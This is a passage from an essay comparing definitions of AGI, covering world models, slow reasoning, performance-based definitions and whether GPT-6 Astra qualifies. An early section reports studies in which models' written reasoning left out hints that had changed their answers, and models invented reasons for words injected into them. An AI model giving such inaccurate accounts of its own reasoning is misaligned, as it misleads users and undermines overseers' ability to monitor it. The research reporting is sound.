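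Lindsey also made a model write a word that didn't fit, such as "bread", and asked whether the word was intentional. The model normally answered that it was an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity, it tended to answer that the word was intentional and invent a reason for it. Its answers evidently depended on some record of its earlier state and not only on the text, but that record was easy to alter.

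Others have found the ability fragile. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) obtained the same 20% from a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, but its performance collapsed when they asked similar questions in a different form. The model was better at judging an injection's strength than identifying its content. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, 2026) found that a mid-sized model almost always denied an injection even when its internal activity showed one. After the researchers gave it an accurate account of how such introspection could work, its detection rate rose from under 1% to roughly 40%. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has no access to its own states.

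### Whether the working is the real reason

A model's written reasoning may leave out what decided its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

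Nwadike and colleagues accept that the working can be unfaithful in this way but consider this a fault to measure and reduce. They suggest changing a step that ought to affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes. They also cite Zaman and Srivastava (2025), who argue that a hint can influence the answer through the written steps without the model mentioning it. The evaluation organisation METR found in August 2025 that models nearly always wrote out their use of a hint if using it took several steps. The argument about single passes would predict this, because a model can use a simple hint in one pass without mentioning it but has to write out the steps to use a complicated one.

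A definition of AGI that required accurate introspection would probably exclude people. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right and said they chose it for its quality. It is more useful to require an AGI to show working that other people can check. Nwadike and colleagues call working *valid* if each step is correct and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. The Riemann proof is valid even if Claude could not accurately describe how it found the proof.

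### Reasoning without a world model

Betker lists the world model and slow reasoning separately. Many researchers who work on robots and agents, however, think that genuine reasoning includes a world model, because reasoning means simulating what would happen under different choices, as LeCun's planning mode does.

Nwadike and colleagues reject this as a matter of definition. They accept that a world model is often critical for a robot, but say that requiring one "conflates the information a system has with the computation it performs". Mathematics, formal logic and puzzles have explicit rules that can be learned without moving around in the world. A system that searches for a proof is reasoning, whatever it knows about the physical world. They add that models can learn a good deal about the world indirectly, through language.

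A defender of the other view could reply that mathematics has a world model too. Given the state of a proof and a proposed step, Lean determines the next state exactly, so it is an action-conditioned predictor that is never wrong. The Riemann proof would then show how far reasoning can go when it is given a perfect predictor.

The reply is correct about Lean, but its point supports keeping the two requirements separate. If a program outside the model can do the predicting, searching and predicting are different abilities, and a system may be excellent at one and poor at the other. A robot with a mathematician's ability to search but a poor model of plumbing could consider hundreds of possible repairs, predict the result of each one wrongly, and choose one that floods the kitchen. Nwadike and colleagues' definition also has the drawback that a simple file-search program meets it. Betker excludes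 such a program by requiring a system to handle arbitrary topics.

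## Definitions by performance alone

Finding out whether a trained system contains one of Betker's three parts can take a long time. One study found impossible streets in the Manhattan taxi model's routes, and two years later another found a good map inside the model. Anyone could have counted the model's illegal turns on the first day. Five well-known definitions avoid this search by judging only what a system achieves, though they disagree about what counts as an achievement.

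### A sum over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reduced a long list of expert definitions to one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this definition into a formula. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, so an examiner can set it a task without using language, as a trainer does by giving a dog treats.

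Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
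| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in its description. They could not weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many, and they wanted to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

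Two games adapted from the paper show how the sum works. In the first, the agent presses "up" or "down". After an opening press that earns no reward, the agent earns 1/2^k in round k if its press differs from the previous one. In the second, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting in round k earns 1/2^(k+4). Climbing earns nothing, but the agent slides down in the next round, and sliding in round k earns 1/2^k. An agent that always climbs therefore earns a total of 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, and one that always rests earns 1/16.

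Suppose the shortest programs for the two games are 3 and 5 bits long, though real ones would be longer. The weights are then 1/8 and 1/32, and an agent that plays both games perfectly scores 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 1/3 = 0.135.

| Agent | Pressing game | Slide game | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays both perfectly | 1 | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| Alternates, but always rests | 1 | 0.063 | 0.127 |
| Chooses at random | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.070 |
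| Always climbs, but always presses "up" | 0 | 0.333 | 0.010 |

The slide specialist comes last because it scores nothing in the simpler game. Deep Blue would get a very low score for a similar reason. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight in the score, and Deep Blue fails at almost everything else.

The weighting is awkward for a definition of AGI because an agent could be hopeless in realistic kitchens and still have a nearly perfect score. If such a kitchen took a million bits to describe, it could add at most 2^(−1,000,000) to the total. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects the preference for simpler ones.

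Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language, so the choice of language can change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the formula into a practical test.

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, is also incomputable. It considers every environment that fits its history, gives more weight to simpler ones, and works through all possible futures before each action. It therefore has a world model and slow reasoning in an extreme form, although the formula requires neither.

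### More skill from less experience

François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes this as the ratio of learning speed to experience and prior knowledge.

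Suppose two robots repair heating systems equally well, but one practised on 10,000 boilers and the other on ten. A family with a cold house has no reason to prefer either, though Chollet would call the second more intelligent. LeCun's comparison between self-driving cars and teenage learners relies on the same idea.

It is hard to measure what a system knew at the start. The teenager inherited a great deal from evolution before her first lesson, and it is unclear how to quantify that. Chollet proposes comparing machines with people on tasks that draw on similar basic knowledge. His measure also departs from the ordinary meaning of intelligence, since a child who learns quickly could outrank an experienced surgeon who now learns slowly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence consists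 only of that.

### Work that people pay for

Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must be highly autonomous and do most economically valuable work better than people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, approve of defining AGI without reference to mechanism and of using economic value as a yardstick. But they point out that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that a system creates economic value only once somebody deploys it. For example, a machine that could do a lawyer's job might create no economic value if the law barred it from court.

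A system's economic value also may not match its general ability. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) notes that a generally intelligent system could be too expensive for anyone to use, while a narrow program for predicting protein structures could be worth a lot of money.

A small change in this kind of definition can have a large effect on forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), adopts a definition close to OpenAI's but puts less emphasis on autonomy. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier, but the 69-year gap shows how much a forecast depends on whether the definition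 includes deployment.

### Levels and percentiles

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, grades a system on performance and generality. To reach a level as a general AI, a system must meet that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The scheme compares the system with adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent in it.

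| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Definition of AGI that Morris and colleagues place there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's, which the chatbots of 2023 already met |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Many others, including Shane Legg's |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
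| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | |

A system can be high on one scale and low on the other. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the example of AlphaGo, which is superhuman at Go but not even competent at anything else. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the scheme recognises only two degrees of generality, "narrow" and "general", and according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they proposed five.

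The scheme came without a set of tasks, so different examiners could give the same system different grades. A later Google DeepMind team that included Morris and Legg began to address this in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Each system gets a percentile for each faculty, and a system below the human median on any of them is likely to struggle with some real work. The tests are still incomplete, with large gaps in areas such as attention and learning.

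### Ten domains at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. It scores systems as a percentage across ten domains taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Each domain contributes up to 10%, and only a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

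| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

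These scores date from 2025, but Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures in November 2026.

The breakdown is more informative than the total. A system could score 90% without being able to store any new long-term memories, and few employers would consider a colleague like that nearly complete. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote seven months earlier, had raised the problem of uneven abilities. It called AGI a vague goalpost because an AI might automate much of the economy before it could fold clothes, and recommended watching for specific dangerous abilities instead.

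Aguilera Briones credits the definition with taking its domains from a theory that the definition's proponents cannot revise. But the proponents still had to choose the weights and adapt the human tests to machines, and they do not say whether a system may wait for a prompt before it shows an ability.

The theory also gives "general intelligence" a different meaning from the one in the total. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use the term for the correlation between abilities, not the number of them. On four benchmarks, one common factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Models may have become more capable but less general in the psychologists' sense, although four models are far too few to establish a trend.

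### Bodies, speed and reasoning

| Definition | Body | Speed | Slow reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Any channel for observations and actions will do | Learning in fewer rounds helps; thinking time has no effect | Not named |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Not required | Counts experience, not seconds | Not named |
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | Matters only where the work is urgent | Not named |
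| Levels of AGI | Physical tasks add generality but are optional | Not named | Not named |
| Ten cognitive domains | Excluded | A tenth of the score | A tenth of the score |

The charter leaves unclear whether AGI needs a body, because physical work such as nursing, building and cooking is economically valuable too. Morris and colleagues think OpenAI did not mean to include such work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. This is weak evidence, as a company may close a division because the work is too hard at the time. Even if physical work counts, a system without a body might qualify if desk work made up more than half of the total, which depends on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages.

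Morris and colleagues accept that a system may need a body to acquire the knowledge for some cognitive tasks. A body would then be part of one route to AGI, but not part of the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. This fits the case of the paralysed physicist. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), however, gives sensorimotor ability half of its generality score, so a system with perfect cognitive results and no body would get 50%.

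Universal intelligence doesn't measure thinking time, because it assumes the environment stays still until the agent acts. In such a world, the cup sliding off the robot's tray would hang in the air until the robot had decided what to do. Hendrycks and colleagues test reaction time, reading speed and how fast a system moves a virtual mouse. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring response speed for every faculty but don't count speed itself as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

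In the ten-domain definition, on-the-spot reasoning covers deduction, induction, planning, working out what other people think, and inferring a hidden rule from feedback. None of the five definitions mentions a world model. The closest Hendrycks and colleagues come to one is a question about what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, which they classify as general knowledge.

Some definitions that appear to consider only performance also depend on how a system works. Burnell and colleagues say they judge what a system does, not how it does it, but they add that automatic pattern matching would not usually count as reasoning. An examiner who sees only correct answers cannot always tell whether the system reasoned or matched patterns.

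### The case for looking only at results

A definition of AGI based only on performance cannot be wrong about which components matter, because it doesn't include any. Gubrud's 1997 definition required AGI to rival the brain in complexity and speed, and Morris and colleagues reply that today's language models have succeeded without learning the way people do. If Betker had specified a mechanism for slow reasoning, he might have excluded the reasoning models that appeared soon after his post.

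Outsiders can also measure a system's performance without the developer's help. Burnell and colleagues note that companies often keep the inner workings of new systems secret, and recommend testing each system as a whole, including its built-in tools. They accept the drawback that a model then seems to become more intelligent when engineers improve the software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

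However, a performance definition is testable only if it specifies the tasks. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a claim of generality has no definite meaning without a set of tasks, the frequency of each one, a way to score success and a limit on resources, and proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can change whether a system qualifies. Suppose a robot must complete 95% of repairs to qualify, and fails only when a valve has jammed. It qualifies if 4% of repairs involve jammed valves, but not in an older neighbourhood where 6% do.

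### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation without thinking. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation up to, say, an hour long, and keep those in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line from it. Block considered this machine about as intelligent as a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers came from the programmers.

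Nobody could build Block's table. People can predict English well enough to compress it to about one bit per character, according to Legg and Hutter, which implies roughly 2^1,000, or 10^301, sensible texts of 1,000 characters, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. But Block's argument requires only that the table be possible in principle. If a table can match an intelligent person's behaviour without being intelligent, then intelligence must involve more than behaviour.

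A larger table could in principle meet most of the definitions above. It could even come arbitrarily close to the maximum universal intelligence, because complicated environments and distant rewards add less and less to the sum. Legg and Hutter accept this, and do not mind if a machine is absurdly inefficient as long as it solves a huge range of problems. That is sensible for someone who wants the problems solved, but it conflicts with what most people mean by "intelligent". Chollet's definition avoids this problem, because the table's programmers supplied every answer in advance and the table acquires no skill of its own.

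In practice, the worry is about much smaller tables. Legg and Hutter themselves describe a program made of separate routines for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies, which might get a respectable IQ score but be almost useless for anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues specify abilities instead of a fixed set of questions, so examiners can always write new questions, and Burnell and colleagues want private questions and independent audits. These precautions work against memorised answers, but less well against routines for familiar types of question.

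Any test samples only a few of the tasks that a system will face. The best reason to keep an interest in the system's parts is that knowing it has an accurate world model gives some reason to expect success at the other tasks. Morris and colleagues allow that research into how neural networks work may eventually provide measures of process that a definition could use.

### Whether people are general

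Most of these definitions use people as a standard, and critics object that "human-level" does not specify which people. Majumdar calls the comparison sociological because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. Burnell and colleagues largely answer this objection by naming a population to sample.

A deeper objection is that people do not have general intelligence. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a company unveiling a human-level AI that fails when a customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to remember a phone number. The company replies that most people would fail too. Yampolskiy reserves "AGI" for a system that can learn anything any other agent can learn, which no person can do.

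He quotes an example from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres carry signals from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them and reconnected them in a random but fixed order, every signal would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the patient would never learn to see as well as before, even after surgery in infancy. A computer that treated all inputs alike would be unaffected. Human vision therefore depends on a particular arrangement of the input, and people don't notice this limit because they never encounter scrambled input.

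In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, build on this view. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required and that people mistake this for generality. In their example, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer program can easily beat him. They reject definitions based on human abilities or paid work as inconsistent, since neither covers everything, and they reject universal intelligence as infeasible.

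Their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. They expect it to come from specialisation, because a system that uses all its resources for protein folding should fold proteins better than one that must also fold laundry. They think world models will help but do not require them.

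### General does not mean universal

When LeCun stated this view earlier, Demis Hassabis replied, with Elon Musk's support, that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of each and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

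They are right about that, but "general" does not mean "unlimited". A general practitioner, for example, does not perform heart surgery. Chollet calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider a contradiction, but he is using the word in the ordinary way. If generality is always relative to a set of tasks, as Majumdar argues, then the tasks that people do are an obvious set to choose, because homes, workplaces and laws are designed around human abilities. We can still measure progress beyond a human standard, as the superhuman level in Morris and colleagues' scheme shows.

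The case against feasibility is also weaker than it looks. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. Legg and Hutter had already replied in 2007 that the theorem assumes equal weights for all problems, while their formula weights them unequally. Their formula is also a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. Goldfeder and colleagues add that finite resources spread over endless tasks leave almost nothing for each, but this assumes that learning one task helps little with the next. They concede that learning one task can help with related ones, as it did for Figure's household robots.

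The proposed replacement has some of the same faults. It still uses human performance as its threshold, and it leaves "utility" undefined, so it is unclear which tasks outside the human range a system must learn. Speed of adaptation is worth measuring, but the result depends on whether it is measured in hours, examples or computing power, and on how much knowledge the system started with. Chollet's definition at least requires an examiner to account for prior knowledge and experience.

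Specialists may well do best at single tasks, but restoring the heat in a house takes plumbing, eyesight, a phone call and some idea of what the family can afford, so something has to choose the specialists and combine their work. Goldfeder and colleagues expect engineers to build that coordination. A team of specialists that worked together well enough could count as a general system under all five performance definitions, because none requires a single network to do all the work.

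## Which existing systems each definition includes

In September 2026 two executives suggested that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched the model on 3 September. He told reporters "I think it might be about this model" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

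### What Brockman and Huang claimed

The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Brockman said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he guessed that most people's threshold for AGI would fall at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one. A reporter at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Siegler, quoting The New Stack, writes that Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and noted that it no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft.

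Huang said without qualification that AGI had arrived. His post said Astra was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and promised 400,000 more. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia sold those chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. His financial stake is a reason to ask what he meant by the claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

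AGI Society found that neither man named a definition. The Next Web disputes this for Brockman, saying he was using OpenAI's definition, systems generally smarter than humans. AGI Society's reading fits Brockman's words better, because that phrase appears in the reporters' explanations and not in his quoted remarks, and he told Stratechery that people have their own definitions of AGI.

Earlier in the year, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, by which he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World reports that he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. An agent could therefore meet Huang's definition and still be unable to run a company for a decade.

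AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, and found that none is generally accepted. Astra had results on several of the abilities these tests cover, but nobody had tested it directly on others. For Turing's imitation game, for example, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. A more capable internal model found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Betker's definition implies the same rule, because it requires one agent to combine all the parts.

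### Seven cases

The table applies the definitions to Astra in two roles and to five other cases. The column requiring all three parts uses Betker's definition, with any responsive environment allowed, because he called a body typical without requiring one.

| Case | Physical body | Any responsive environment | World model | Slow reasoning | All three parts | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
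| GPT-6 Astra answering questions | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| GPT-6 Astra operating a computer | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Household robot (Figure's Helix 2.5) | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Waymo's driver | Yes | Yes | Roads only | Driving only | No | No |
| AlphaZero | No | Disputed | Its games only | Its games only | No | No |
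| A cat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| A person with severe paralysis | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network evaluates a position quickly, and a slower search then examines possible continuations. The search uses the rules of the game, which programmers supplied, so its predictions about the board are perfect. Within these games, AlphaZero has everything Betker asks for, including a fast judgement and a slow one. Only two of his adjectives could exclude it. The environment must be "complex", which a chessboard may or may not be, and the agent must be able to reason about "arbitrary" topics, which AlphaZero can't. The Waymo driver also fails the "arbitrary" requirement. It has to anticipate what a cyclist will do and choose a route around a parked van, but it can't reason about unrelated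 topics, such as how a boiler works.

Anyone who drops those adjectives and simply checks for parts will therefore count a chess program as an AGI.

Figure's "System 2" network may give the household robot slow reasoning, but it would not qualify under LeCun's definition. It is also unclear whether the robot has a world model. A robot that can make a stranger's bed has presumably learned a good deal about how sheets behave, but it might have learned only reactions, without any predictions that a planner could use. The robot completes little more than half of the chores it has practised, and it cannot attempt most desk work.

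A cat can anticipate where a shelf is and whether it will hold its weight. It may also think before a difficult jump, which could count as some slow reasoning on a lenient reading. But it can't reason about arbitrary topics, so it doesn't meet Betker's definition.

The person with severe paralysis fails the strictest version of the body requirement, which requires a way to move or handle things. She would meet a version that requires only a living body with senses. She passes the other component tests because she can observe a room, direct a helper and see what happens.

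The performance definitions can exclude her. If she can't press a button quickly, she loses points for speed under the ten-domain definition of Hendrycks and colleagues and misses the 100% it requires. OpenAI's charter excludes everyone, because no individual outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Neither definition was meant for people, but Wang's first criterion was that a definition of intelligence should include ordinary human beings. By that criterion, these definitions can at best describe one kind of machine.

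Astra is a disputed case when it only answers questions in a chat window, because a conversation counts as an environment only on a lenient reading. The same weights qualify once OpenAI connects them to a mouse and keyboard, because Betker's definition describes an agent, and that connection is part of the agent.

### One model, two scores

The best evidence about Astra's world model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games. The player has to explore, guess the goal, work out how the game behaves and then plan, which is close to a small version of Betker's cycle. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error scores poorly. The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public.

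Earlier in 2026, the best models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In the standard setup, the model keeps only the visible notes that it chooses to carry forward. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, also keeps its hidden reasoning, and it summarises a long conversation when space runs out. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, so it helps to see them side by side:

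| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The bottom row complicates the usual explanation. With effort set to "none", the model should have little or no hidden reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. Some of the gain probably comes from keeping a better record of the game, which seems to have helped more here than long reasoning.

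OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the benchmark's standard setup was unfair. GPT-5.6 Sol lost all its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. It also lost the oldest moves once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use both settings, so the higher score is closer to what customers get.

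ARC Prize reports both results and says they measure different things. The standard setup compares models on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. In the Chinese commentary *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, 吴 (2026) similarly considers 62.7% closer to a measure of the model and 99.9% a measure of a complete system that engineers have optimised.

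A component definition should be applied to the complete system, including its memory. Betker's coherence test already requires a memory that lasts as long as the job. A system's performance with only written notes is weak evidence of how well it would perform with its memory intact.

That answer needs a limit, or a company could add a human expert and call the result a system. It seems reasonable to require that the additions work without a person's help during the task, and that the company choose them before giving the system the task. The adapter appears to meet both conditions, since OpenAI states that its two settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. A claim should also name the combination, because the 99.9% is the score of "Astra with its reasoning kept" and not of the weights alone.

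Astra's lower score, the standard result of 62.7%, also seems respectable by human standards. OpenAI estimated in July that the average human tester would get about 48% on the public games, though the comparison is rough because Astra's score comes from a different set of games.

Whichever score one uses, Astra's notes are good evidence that it builds world models. It recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make, in a shorthand it invented during the game. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze with moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find a route, others to model combat and the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what it observed. The last program is an almost literal implementation of the fifth step of Betker's cycle. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint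 performance of the model and its software.

The dispute in the table is about robustness. ARC-AGI-3's games are unfamiliar, but they follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike the problem of dealing with a pipe that corrodes over ten winters. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and it said before anyone solved the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the games measure "a very specific part of AGI" and that there may never be a single test for all of it.

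### Working at a computer

Astra is less impressive when the task looks like office work. OpenAI gives these scores:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, operating a desktop computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam, complex professional tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench, office workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |

The OSWorld figure includes credit for partly finished tasks and covers only tasks that work offline, so it doesn't measure the share of jobs an employer could hand over. The AutomationBench score rose fastest, more than doubling from one model to the next, but is still below 50%.

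These results are enough to fill in the environment cell in the table, because Astra observes a computer and acts on it. They don't show whether it has all three parts, because a failed task might reflect a bad prediction, a poor plan or missing information, and the totals don't distinguish between them. Betker also doesn't require success. An agent that pursued every AutomationBench task sensibly and finished 41.4% of them could meet his definition. A higher-scoring agent would fail to meet it if it strayed from the task whenever a job ran long.

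### How long an agent stays on one task

Betker's test is coherence over time, so measurements of task length should be the most relevant evidence, though they are harder to interpret than they seem.

The best-known method comes from METR. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Length means the time a person would need, so a model with a one-hour result may have worked for only five minutes. The best result in March 2025, now long out of date, was a little under an hour, and the length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

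OpenAI's figures for OSWorld 2.0 measure the time the model itself takes. In a simulation, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, took roughly 75 and scored lower. The extra time reflects slower work rather than greater coherence.

Some agents work for much longer, as Claude did for about eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem. But the theorem stayed the same throughout, whereas a family may change what it wants partway through a task.

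A direct test of coherence would therefore interrupt the agent. An examiner could set a week-long job, ask an unrelated question on the second day, add a requirement on the third and break something on the fourth, then check whether the agent was still pursuing the client's original request. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes treated a user's correction as a new goal and dropped the original request. It says Astra handles this better, but gives no figure for the improvement.

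Memory also helps here. When a long Codex session fills the space available to the model, older versions compress everything into a summary, which can omit why a repair failed. Astra can keep separate notes and search the earlier record. Brockman told Stratechery that whether an agent remembers through its weights or a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it learns and adapts. Sutton would object that notes don't change the model. Brockman is right about a single repair, but it is less clear that notes are enough for learning a trade over several years.

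### Early chatbots and a ten-task bet

Astra's entry in the performance column is disputed because the definitions set different thresholds. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google sets the lowest, telling Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He accepts that language models learn a narrow task, predicting the next word, but argues that the task is special because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world. People can ask a language model for anything, unlike a chess engine, which only chooses moves.

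Musser objects that people who lose language through brain damage can often still do mathematics, play chess or compose music, so language is a separate faculty in humans. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division. This is a fair defence of his claim about machines, which dates AGI to several years before Astra.

Neither Agüera y Arcas's view nor Betker's requires a system to succeed at what it attempts. The chatbots of 2023 would attempt almost any question but often got it wrong. Betker would still exclude them, because they had nothing to act on and little ability to reason at length. But anyone who defends Betker's decision to ignore success can't easily dismiss Agüera y Arcas's view on the ground that early models often failed.

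The sceptic Gary Marcus sets a much higher threshold. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten tasks for a bet about AI progress, at odds of 10 to 1. The tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, learning a new video game within hours, writing a long, bug-free program from a plain description, converting published proofs into a form a computer can check, writing a Pulitzer-level book and making a Nobel-level discovery. According to AGI Society, success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality.

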